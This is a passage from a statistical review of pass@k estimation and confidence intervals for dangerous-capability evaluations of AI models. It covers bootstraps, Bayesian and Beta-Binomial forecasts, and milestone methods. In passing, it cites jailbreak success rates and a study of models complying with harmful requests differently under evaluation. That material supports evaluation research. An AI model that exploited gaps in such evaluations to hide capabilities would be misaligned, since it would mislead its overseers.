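As replacements, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The Wilson interval contains every candidate true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. Its width therefore stays positive when every attempt fails. Bowyer and colleagues advise against Clopper-Pearson intervals because they are usually wider than necessary.

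Their main test favours the Bayesian interval because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. They also tried other distributions, including one concentrated around a success rate of one in six. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but generally still covered the true rate at least as well as the normal intervals.

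For dangerous capabilities, coverage at low success rates matters more than the average over all rates. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and makes one attempt at each. The next table gives the coverage of four two-sided 95% intervals, and the upper limit that each reports if all 20 attempts fail (own calculation):

| Method | Coverage at a true rate of 5% | Upper limit after 20 failures |
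|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 64% | 0% |
| Wilson | 92% | 16.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 92% | 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98% | 16.8% |

In this example, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss the true rate only when three or more attempts succeed, which puts the whole interval above the true rate. That error is harmless for an inability claim. After 20 failures the three alternatives nearly agree, so an evaluator loses little by using Clopper-Pearson, whose coverage is guaranteed at every true rate.

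Another of their simulations is closer to an evaluation with repeated attempts, because questions in the same group share a success probability, as attempts at one task do. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that estimated both the overall success rate and the differences between groups had correct coverage at every test size. The simulated data again came from the distributions this model assumes, but its coverage stayed close to correct when the researchers changed the distribution of the overall rate.

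Bowyer and colleagues discuss pass@k in an appendix but don't test it. They suggest a similar Bayesian model and write that they don't know how best to build a normal-approximation interval. For a large suite, one can be built from the standard error of the tasks' combinatorial estimates, so their doubt is more justified for small suites.

### Coverage depends on the target

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that resampling attempts and resampling tasks answer different questions. They fitted a distribution of success probabilities to the LeetCode results of each of three models. From each distribution they simulated 1,000 evaluations with 99 tasks and five attempts per task. They then checked six 95% intervals for average success against both the population average and the true average on the 99 simulated tasks. The ranges below are across the three models, and the widths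 are for one of them, Qwen-Plus:

| Interval | Contains the population average | Contains the fixed-suite average | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task bootstrap | 93.5–94.8% | 100% | 16.9 |
| Two-stage bootstrap | 94.9–95.6% | 100% | 17.3 |
| Standard error of the task scores | 92.7–94.9% | 100% | 17.1 |
| Attempt bootstrap | 10.8–45.5% | 86.3–90.5% | 3.6 |
| Attempt-only standard error | 11.7–48.4% | 91.3–94.5% | 4.1 |
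| Pooling all attempts | 60.2–71.5% | 99.6–100% | 8.4 |

An interval made by resampling attempts would miss the true value for the wider population of tasks more than half the time. For Qwen-Turbo, the model whose results varied most across tasks, it would miss 89% of the time, because resampling attempts gives an interval 1.4 points wide, while resampling tasks gives one 18.3 points wide.

Even for the fixed suite, the attempt bootstrap's coverage falls short of 95%, partly because it understates the spread. The attempt-only standard error corrects that understatement and improves coverage, but only to 91.3% for Qwen-Turbo. That model solves most tasks on every attempt or on none, so the variance estimate is unreliable because it depends entirely on the few tasks with mixed results.

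This simulation used 99 tasks, about five times as many as a suite of 20 dangerous-capability tasks. Its success probabilities came from models that solved between about a third and four fifths of the problems. The task bootstrap's good coverage under those conditions doesn't show that it works when successes are rare.

### More inputs or more repeats

Indeed's engineers ran a similar test in which a model sorts inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. They used 100, 200 or 400 inputs and up to five runs per input, and simulated 2,000 evaluations for each combination. With 200 inputs, five ways of bootstrapping gave these results:

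| Strategy | Runs per input | Coverage | Mean width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs, one run each | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Resample inputs with all their runs (task bootstrap) | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Resample inputs, then runs (two-stage bootstrap) | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Resample inputs, keep one random run | 5 | 100% | 12.7 |
| Take the most common answer, then resample inputs | 5 | 0% | 8.9 |

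The two-stage bootstrap's intervals cover the truth too often in Indeed's simulation, though their coverage was close to 95% for Zhou and colleagues. The results differ because the bootstrap counts attempt noise twice, which matters more when the intraclass correlation is low. That correlation was about 0.025 in Indeed's simulation and between 0.59 and 0.96 in the LeetCode simulations.

The last strategy fails because it estimates the wrong quantity. If a model choosing between two answers is right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. An interval around 78% will usually miss 70%, and it will miss more often as more data narrow it.

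The same difference in correlation determines whether to add inputs or repeat runs. In Indeed's simulation, five runs on each of 100 inputs gave an interval 8.4 points wide, compared with 9.0 points for one run on each of 400 inputs. Repeats were nearly as useful as new inputs because the inputs hardly differed in difficulty. At the median correlation of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues measured, going from one run per input to five would narrow the interval by only 11% (own calculation).

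On real data, extra runs can help very little or a great deal. The engineers used five runs to compare two ways of prompting models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On its mathematics questions, the extra runs narrowed the interval for the difference by 3% for one model and by 54% for another. They therefore suggest starting with three or five runs and estimating the correlation before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget. When Zhou and colleagues tested a small pilot of this kind, two runs on half of their problems estimated the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.03 from one of 0.74.

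The smallest test that Indeed's engineers simulated has 100 inputs, far more than most dangerous-capability suites have. They note that Field and Welsh (2007), working with far fewer groups, found that resampling whole groups consistently understated the variance.

### Coverage for pass@k itself

The task bootstrap should work for pass@k on large suites much as it does for average success, because a suite's pass@k is also an average of task scores. It can fail on small suites, as the examples in earlier sections show.

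An evaluator draws four tasks from the earlier population, where each task has p = 0 or p = 0.1 and the average pass@5 is 0.205. She makes ten attempts at each task and reports the average combinatorial estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Her interval contains 0.205 about 78% of the time (own calculation, summing over every possible set of scores). Nearly all the misses come from suites where every attempt fails, which gives an interval of 0 ± 0.

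Twenty tasks aren't enough either if few tasks in the population are solvable. Suppose 5% of tasks have p = 0.1 and the rest are impossible. With 100 attempts per task and k = 50, the estimate for a solvable task is almost always close to 1, so each task in effect scores 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues simulated the same situation with single answers instead of tasks. The normal interval's coverage here is again 64% (own calculation). In 36% of evaluations the suite contains no solvable task.

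The attempt bootstrap also loses coverage when k is at least 2, because its resamples centre too low. When half the tasks have p = 0 and half have p = 0.1, with ten attempts per task and k = 5, the centre is about 0.030 too low. With 20 tasks, the interval is wide enough to contain the true fixed-suite value about 80% of the time. With 200 tasks, it extends only about 0.024 to either side, and coverage falls to about a third (own calculation). As with the majority vote in Indeed's simulation, a larger suite makes coverage worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

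A real analysis with 20 items shows how rare outcomes can also distort the task bootstrap. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 84 generations per item, and one of the effects it estimated was on how often two models complied with harmful requests. The standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025, usually considered significant, while resampling the items gave 0.18. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but some resamples contained almost no harmful compliance, and their unstable standard errors raised the p-value. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result. That choice is hard to justify from the simulations above, since large-sample formulas tend to understate uncertainty with so few items.

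### Replacing pass@k with a success rate

Hariri and colleagues propose a different measure because pass@k is noisy. When answers are only right or wrong, their uniform prior gives an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2) for each question. The model's score is the average of these estimates, and an exact formula gives its standard deviation. The method also allows partial credit by giving each grade of answer its own probability and weight.

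They tested how many attempts it takes to rank models reliably on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Eleven models made 80 attempts at each problem, and the reference ranking was the one from all 80. A ranking had settled once it matched the reference and no longer changed as more attempts came in. The average number of attempts per problem was:

| Problem set | Bayesian score | Best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 |
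|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |

Even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 attempts on AIME 2025. Ten attempts were enough for an approximate ranking, with a rank correlation with the reference above 0.9 on all four sets.

The comparison is weaker evidence about pass@k than it appears from these numbers. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as their average success rates. The reference ranking also orders the models by average success, over the 80 attempts. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each score recovers that ranking, and pass@k may rank the models differently no matter how many attempts they make.

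Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first has the higher average success rate, 50% against 30%, but its pass@8 is also 50%, while the second model's is 94% (own calculation). Someone who can make eight attempts and recognise a success would do much better with the second model. If the problems were steps in a cyberattack, someone who ranked the models by average success would misjudge which was more dangerous.

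An evaluator could use the per-question posteriors to compute pass@k instead of the average, but a uniform prior can make that estimate far too high, as the earlier example of a suite without successes shows. The exact one-task variance derived earlier is a closed formula, contrary to another objection from Hariri and colleagues, that pass@k has no such formula for its variance.

They did not measure the coverage of their intervals, but one simulation provides similar evidence. Two simulated models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 attempts per question, the method gave about 87% confidence in its ranking of the two, and the ranking was correct in 83.7% of simulations. After 199 attempts, the confidence was 95% and the ranking was correct in 94.7% of simulations. The stated confidence is therefore roughly right for the fixed suite, at least for success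 rates far from zero.

Thirty questions is close to the size of a dangerous-capability suite, but the method's uncertainty accounts only for chance in the attempts. Also accounting for the choice of questions makes rankings much less certain. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on 99 LeetCode problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

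Simulations assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed, while repeated runs of a real benchmark show how much scores vary in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that automated tests check. The study combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

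The share of issues solved in a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. They calculate that with this much variation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. These figures are for the fixed suite of 500 issues.

The agents' runs still varied when the temperature was set to zero. Small differences in computation led to different text, usually within the first 1% of a run, and the agents then took different paths. In two runs on the same issue, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. For one agent, temperature zero lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% and left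 the variation between runs unchanged.

Bjarnason and colleagues also computed pass@k with the combinatorial estimator. Allowing five attempts raised one agent's success rate from 34.4% to 52.9% and another's from 63.5% to 76.2%. The largest gain was 24.9 points, from 35.4% to about 60%, for an agent at temperature zero, so repeated attempts can make a difference even at that setting.

They report these pass@5 values without intervals, but the size of the benchmark limits the error. With 500 tasks and ten attempts each, random variation in the attempts adds a 95% margin of error of at most 2.9 points. If the issues count as a random sample from the task population, the margin on the 52.9% is at most about 4.4 points (own calculation). The gains from extra attempts are much larger than both margins.

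On a suite of only 20 tasks of similar difficulty, both margins would be five times as wide, at about 14 and 22 points. The standard deviation between single runs would rise from 1.5 to 7.5 points if attempts at different tasks are independent (own calculation).

Further attempts can also solve many more tasks even when the average success rate is steady across runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an earlier coding agent, built on GPT-4, on a smaller version of the benchmark. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues in each run, but it solved different issues in different runs, and it solved 32.7% of them at least once.

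## Experiments on rare success: estimating pass@k beyond the attempts made

An evaluator who can make ten attempts at a task may worry about an attacker who can make 1,000. Ten attempts give no unbiased estimate of pass@1000, and the exact limits that need no assumptions approach 100% as k grows past n. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast pass@k by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities across tasks and fitting it to a few attempts per task. Others have split a task into stages, tested each stage and multiplied the results. Both approaches can give a much lower figure than the exact limits, but only because of their assumptions.

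### Power laws in long records

Testing a forecast of pass@1000 requires far more than 1,000 recorded attempts per task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran language models 10,000 times on each of more than 100 problems from several mathematics and programming datasets. They also made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues.

| Model and problems | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
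|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (programming) | 0.02% at k = 1 | 7.1% at k = 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% at k = 1 | 57% at k = 10,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% at k = 100 | 98.4% at k = 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% at k = 1 | 56% at k = 250 |

Pythia-160M solves more than half of these MATH problems within 10,000 attempts, but a small test could easily miss this. An evaluator who made ten attempts at each of 20 problems picked at random from the set would expect 0.54 successes in total, so at least 46% of such tests would produce none (own calculation). In the same record, all eight Pythia models appear unable to solve CodeContests problems, since none solved a single one in 10,000 attempts.

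Brown and colleagues found that most of the curves roughly follow

pass@k ≈ exp(−A × k^(−b))

where A and b are positive constants fitted to each model and problem set. When pass@k is close to 1, this means that the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, falls as a power of k. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the failure rate. The fit is looser than the scaling laws for training, and it is poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

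A power law is surprising because the failure rate on a single task, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to the share of tasks with very small p. After 1,000 attempts, a task with p = 0.01 is still unsolved with probability 0.00004, but a task with p = 0.001 is unsolved with probability 0.37 (own calculation). The average failure rate at large k therefore depends almost entirely on tasks with p of about 1/k or less. If the share of tasks with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b, the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b).

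Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k implies that the distribution of p has this shape near zero. They checked the explanation on the MATH records and on a set of attempts to jailbreak AI models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests. In the jailbreaking data, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attackers had jailbroken that model on every prompt within their budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average.

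The power law rises towards 100% as k grows, so a forecaster who uses it assumes that no task is impossible. They can claim that a model is unlikely to succeed within k attempts, but not that it is unable to succeed at all.

### The Beta-Binomial forecast

If the distribution of p determines the whole curve, an evaluator can estimate that distribution instead of extending the curve. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). A small α puts many tasks close to p = 0.

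For a task drawn from this distribution, the probability of c successes in n attempts is

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the tasks and finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The forecast for any k is then

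pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The ratio of beta functions is a product of k factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that every earlier attempt at the task has failed. The factors rise towards 1 because a task is probably hard if many attempts at it have all failed. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, the average success rate is 10%, and the forecasts are 34% for pass@10, 57% for pass@100 and 73% for pass@1000 (own calculation). If every task had the same 10% success rate, pass@100 would be above 99.99%.

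Kazdan and colleagues argue that earlier forecasting methods failed for statistical reasons. The usual method estimates pass@k for every k up to n and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. But those estimates come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and they also differ in precision. A power law that holds at large k may also not be visible at small k. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

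Schaeffer and colleagues had already tried fitting a distribution by sorting the observed success rates into bins. In their synthetic tests, this estimated the exponent b much better than line fitting did. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned fit puts too many tasks near zero and consistently underestimates pass@k at large k. Fitting the distribution directly to the counts avoids the need for bins.

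They also changed how attempts are allocated. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties broken by fewest attempts. Easy problems soon record a success, which leaves most of the attempts for hard ones. This resembles the best allocation for a simpler estimator, which they derive as proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). That expression peaks at p = 1/(2k), so attempts at problems with p around 0.0005 improve a forecast of pass@1000 the most (own calculation).

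Kazdan and colleagues note that the sampling rule has little advantage when most of the problems are hard, because there are few easy problems to free up attempts for the others. This is the situation in which a dangerous-capability evaluator would most need the rule to help. If the system solves nothing, the rule divides the attempts evenly.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Kazdan and colleagues ran their main test on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful prompts, each with 10,000 recorded attempts. In one comparison, every method received a total of 10,000 attempts for a whole problem set, or around 80 per problem, and predicted pass@k at much larger k. The Beta-Binomial forecasts with adaptive sampling came closest to the full records across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

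Another test used 64 simulated problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. With only 256 attempts in total, the typical error in pass@1000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling, compared with 17 and 5 points for the binned method (converted here from the reported mean squared errors). This test is favourable because the forecaster assumes a Beta distribution, and an even spread is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1.

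Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast can stay wrong even with unlimited attempts at every problem if success rates across problems don't follow a Beta distribution. The forecast converges to the pass@k of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k.

A mixture of several Beta distributions can take more shapes. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted mixtures of up to four, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose the number. Their data covered 104 model-benchmark groups, each consisting of one model's results on one benchmark with 80 attempts per task. They gave the method five attempts per task, asked it for pass@60, and compared the answer with the combinatorial estimate from all 80. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

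| Benchmarks | Groups | Tasks in each | Plug-in estimator | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions, 2024–25 | 80 | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Five mathematics competitions, 2025–26 | 20 | 30–53 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Graduate-level questions in 72 fields | 4 | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The plug-in estimator is a weak baseline here because its downward bias is large when k is 12 times n, but an error of four or five points from five attempts per task is still a good result. On the first group of competitions, the mixture's error fell slowly with more attempts, to 3.8 points with ten, 3.0 with 20 and 2.1 with 40. With 60 attempts, the combinatorial estimator had a lower error than the mixture (1.2 points against 1.7), and Tironi and colleagues recommend it whenever n is at least k.

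The selection criterion chose a single Beta distribution in 95% of all fits. The study therefore mostly supports the Beta-Binomial model further, and provides little evidence on whether mixtures improve on it.

Average errors do not show how uncertain any one forecast is. For 20 models on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the 95% intervals from five attempts per problem had an average width of 25 points for pass@60, 27 points for the mean of pass@1 to pass@60, and 30 points for the probability that all 60 attempts succeed. All 60 intervals, one for each model on each of the three measures, contained the value from 80 attempts per problem.

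That perfect record on AIME doesn't show whether the intervals cover the population value they were built for. They allow for chance in the choice of the 30 problems, but the 80-attempt value is for those same 30 problems. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations at k = 1, population intervals contained the fixed-suite average every time for the same reason. The AIME intervals also depend on the Beta model being right, and don't widen if it is wrong.

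### What n attempts per task cannot reveal

Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of a million tasks and 1% succeed. Every task might have p = 0.01, which would make pass@100 63%, or the system might always solve 1% of the tasks and never solve the rest, which would make pass@100 1%. Both populations produce the same data, and another million tasks with one attempt each wouldn't distinguish them (own calculation). A second attempt at each task would, because successes would repeat on the same tasks in the second population but rarely in the first.

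Singh and Singh prove a general version of this. For a single task, the probability of c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n, as in the earlier proof that no unbiased estimate exists when k is above n. Its average over the population of tasks depends only on the averages of p, p², ..., p^n, which are the first n moments of the distribution of p. The counts determine these moments and nothing else about the distribution. Pass@k is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves the first k moments. The counts therefore determine pass@k when k is at most n, but when k is larger, the moments from n + 1 to k are missing.

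Adding tasks makes estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating higher moments requires more attempts per task. Because p must lie between 0 and 1, the first n moments still confine pass@k to a range, which Singh and Singh show generally has a positive width for every k above n. The exceptions are cases where these moments allow only one distribution of p. For example, if the average of p is exactly zero, p must be zero for every task, but no finite number of failures can establish that the average is exactly zero.

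The main example compares two distributions of p that produce identical counts. In the first, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, p takes only a limited number of values, chosen by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method that replaces an average over an interval with a weighted average over a few points. The counts match because this replacement is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree.

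The smallest interesting case has n = 3. Let half the tasks have p = 0.211 and the other half p = 0.789. After three attempts, a task is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes, just as it would be if p were spread evenly. But the failure rates then separate (own calculation):

| Attempts k | Failure rate, p spread evenly | Failure rate, two values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
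| 100 | 0.99% | about 1 in 40 billion |

The failure rate follows a power law, 1/(k + 1), under the even spread but falls exponentially under the two-value distribution. Both distributions give the same pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3. Singh and Singh carry out the same construction for n = 64, so even with 64 attempts per task, an evaluator can't in general determine whether failure follows a power law.

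The theorem applies when the target is pass@k over the task population. In a fixed suite, more attempts at a task would eventually reveal its success probability p, but this doesn't help an evaluator who stops at n attempts.

### How much the missing moments matter

The practical importance of the theorem depends on how wide the ranges are. Singh and Singh calculated them from the 10,000-attempt records of Brown and colleagues. They treated the observed success rates as the true distribution of p, worked out exactly what counts an evaluation with n attempts per task would produce given unlimited tasks, and found the lowest and highest pass@1000 consistent with those counts. The next table converts their failure rates into pass@1000:

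| Problems and model | From 10,000 attempts | Range for n = 16 | Range for n = 64 | Ratio of highest to lowest failure rate, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% | 1.5 |

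Singh and Singh emphasise the ratios of failure rates, which run from 1.5 to 2,612. These ratios matter to someone who needs a reliable system, but they rank the cases in almost the reverse order of their importance for an inability claim. The largest ratio corresponds to a range of less than eight points in pass@1000, on problems that the model nearly always solves eventually. The smallest corresponds to a range of 27 points, and an evaluator would want to know whether a model solves 22% or 50% of a set of dangerous tasks.

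With 64 attempts per task, the ranges narrow almost to single values, but this assumes that the evaluator knows exactly what share of tasks has each possible success count. The calculation needed arithmetic to 120 decimal places. A real evaluation with 130 tasks can't measure those shares nearly that precisely, so it can't rely on these narrow ranges for forecasting.

Tasks with p between about 1/k and 1/n are the most likely to cause trouble, because they rarely produce a success in n attempts but often do in k. For n = 10 and k = 1,000, that means p between 0.001 and 0.1. But the number of such tasks doesn't predict the width of the range. In one set of synthetic examples, Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks, and the relative width at n = 16 varied by a factor of 28.

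### Which way a forecast errs

Singh and Singh also fitted the Beta-Binomial model to these records, using the counts that 64 attempts per task would produce. For this comparison they gave each problem a slightly adjusted success rate, so that a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts has a small positive p instead of zero. Converted into pass@1000, the results are:

| Problems and model | Adjusted record | Beta-Binomial forecast | Error for an inability claim |
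|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.4% | 91.3% | unsafe |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 97.0% | 95.7% | unsafe |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.999% | cautious |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 31.9% | 27.7% | unsafe |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate was more than 85 times too low, even compared with the low end of the record's 95% interval. The error came from a single problem, which was solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a success rate above 20%. A Beta distribution can't represent one isolated hard problem, so that problem had almost no effect on the fit.

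This error is the most dramatic in the table but the least worrying for a claim of inability, because by understating failure the forecast overstated pass@1000, and only by 0.2 points. The unsafe error is a forecast of pass@k that is too low, which happened on the other three sets, by as much as four points on CodeContests. That four-point error depends heavily on the 87 problems the model never solved. If those are impossible, pass@1000 is 28.7%, which is close to the forecast.

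These errors are small because the fits used 64 attempts per task. With fewer attempts, a Beta-Binomial forecast can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose a fifth of tasks have p = 0.5. In one population the remaining tasks are impossible, and in another they have p = 0.005. With two attempts per task, fitting the model to the exact counts gives (own calculation):

| Remaining tasks | Tasks with no success in two attempts | True pass@1000 | Beta-Binomial forecast |
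|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 85.0% | 20% | 59% |
| p = 0.005 | 84.2% | 99.5% | 64% |

The two populations look almost the same after two attempts, so their forecasts are almost the same, but one is 39 points too high and the other is 36 points too low. The evaluator can't tell from the fit which case she is in, because a Beta distribution matches the counts from two attempts perfectly in both.

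Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that counts from five attempts depend on the distribution of p only through its first five moments, so the data can't determine the parameters of more than two Beta components. Singh and Singh point out that adaptive sampling, which makes more attempts at hard tasks, cannot by itself determine pass@k at large k, and that the evaluator should examine the sampling rule and the assumed model together.

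### The case for forecasting anyway

Forecasters can reply that all prediction goes beyond the data, and that a model should be trusted if it accurately predicts held-out attempts. Their forecasts have done well on that test. The theorem shows that forecasts could be wrong under unusual distributions, but not that real benchmarks have such distributions. Singh and Singh largely agree. They don't reject Beta-Binomial forecasts, and they regard accuracy on held-out attempts as the proper evidence for them. They ask evaluators to report forecasts separately from direct estimates, along with the range that the counts alone allow.

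This reply is strong for ordinary benchmarks. If a Beta-Binomial model has predicted pass@1000 well on ten sets of programming problems, it will probably do well on an eleventh. An evaluator deciding how many attempts to run, or which of two models improves faster with more attempts, has good reason to use its predictions.

The held-out tests are much weaker evidence for a forecast that supports an inability claim, because they come from benchmarks of 30 to several thousand tasks with plenty of successes, while a suite of dangerous-capability tasks may have 20 tasks and one success. The evaluator can't easily run her own held-out test either, since that would take the thousands of attempts the forecast was meant to avoid. Kazdan and colleagues add that they can't measure p below about one in 10,000 from their records, and that AI companies may need forecasts for values of k several orders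 of magnitude above 10,000.

With so few successes, the forecast also becomes extremely unstable. Take 20 tasks with ten attempts each, and fit the Beta-Binomial model by maximum likelihood (own calculation):

| Record | Best-fitting distribution | Forecast pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | every task impossible | 0% |
| One success in 200 attempts | every task has p = 0.005 | 99.3% |
| Ten successes, all on one task | one task in 20 always solved, the rest impossible | 5% |

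A single success raises the forecast from 0% to 99.3%, and nine more on the same task lower it to 5%. The first row, with no successes, matters most. An evaluator who sees only failures and fits this model will forecast failure at any attacker budget, because the likelihood is highest when every p is zero. Adding a prior avoids this, but the prior then determines the forecast.

Forecasts also depend on the scorer. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct couldn't reach 100% on GSM8K because one reference answer was wrong. A very small p can therefore reflect a faulty scorer, and at large k, tasks with this problem account for much of the remaining failure rate. In a dangerous-capability suite, a scorer that rejects a valid attack would make the model look incapable at every k.

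### Estimating a small p from partial progress

Scoring a long task only as pass or fail discards information about partial progress. An agent that fails to set up a server in all ten runs gets the same score as one that completes nine of ten stages every time. Phuong and colleagues (2024) used partial progress to estimate success probabilities too small to observe directly. In their milestone method, evaluators divide a task into stages that the agent must pass in order. They run the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each stage, then multiply the stages' estimated success probabilities.

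Testing each stage of a task separately can greatly lower the upper limit on an agent's success probability. If an agent fails 40 complete runs of a four-stage task, the one-sided 97.5% upper limit on its success probability is 8.8%. Suppose the evaluator instead makes ten attempts at each stage and all 40 fail. If the probability of completing the task is the product of the stages' success probabilities, the corresponding limit is 0.088^4, or about 0.006% (own calculation). Both cases have 40 failures, so the whole reduction comes from assuming that the agent needs four separate successes.

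*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Phuong and colleagues' tests of two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Neither model passed any stage without help in ten runs. Using a uniform prior for each stage, Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability that a complete run succeeds.

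That bound concerns one run, and an attacker may make many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the record allows before the total chance of completing the task could exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer depends on what a failure costs:

| What happens after a failure | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start of the task | 185 attempts at single stages |
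| The agent keeps every stage it has passed | 10 attempts at single stages |
| The attacker makes separate complete runs | 166 runs |

If the agent loses all its progress at each failure, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If it keeps its progress, it can collect the successes one at a time, and its chance grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of attempts when probabilities are small. Real attackers often keep their progress. Someone who has stolen a password still has it if the next step fails, so the figure of ten may be more realistic than 185.

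These numbers all assume that the prepared states are representative, that the agent can't skip a stage or take another route, and that its chance of passing each stage doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The last assumption fails if success at different stages has a common cause. Suppose an agent understands the target system in 10% of its runs, and that it passes both stages of a two-stage task when it understands the system and fails both when it doesn't. Testing the stages separately would show a 10% success rate at each, and multiplying those rates would give an estimate of 1% for the whole task, although the true rate is 10% (own calculation). An alternative route would also make the estimate too low, because the agent could finish without passing the listed stages.

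Phuong and colleagues also proposed expert best-of-N, which measures how much help an agent needs. At a difficult step, an expert chooses the best of N outputs from the agent. The method counts each choice in bits of information and converts the total into an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding alone. Choosing one output from four counts as two bits, or a one-in-four chance. But if two of the four outputs would have worked, the agent's real chance at that step was about one in two. Over three such steps, the estimate is 1/64 and the true probability is about 1/8 (own calculation).

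Højmark and colleagues (2024) analysed the bias and variance of both methods as estimators of a success probability and found that both underestimate it on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that milestone estimates, when compared with end-to-end success rates, can understate what the agent achieves on the complete task. This error is unsafe for an inability claim because it can make an agent look less capable than it is. It is also harder to correct than the bias of the plug-in estimator, since more runs of the same stages would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

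The methods are still useful for measuring partial progress. An agent that passes three of four stages is closer to success than one that passes none, and an evaluator who records only complete failures would miss the difference. Stage results can show which step to test more heavily and whether a new model is closer to completing the task. They can support an upper limit on the probability of completing the task only if the evaluator can also argue that the task can't be completed without passing the stages, that an attacker's agent would find them no easier than the tested agent did, and that the analysis correctly accounts for the consequences of each failure.

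## Published dangerous-capability evaluations: tasks, attempts and reported intervals

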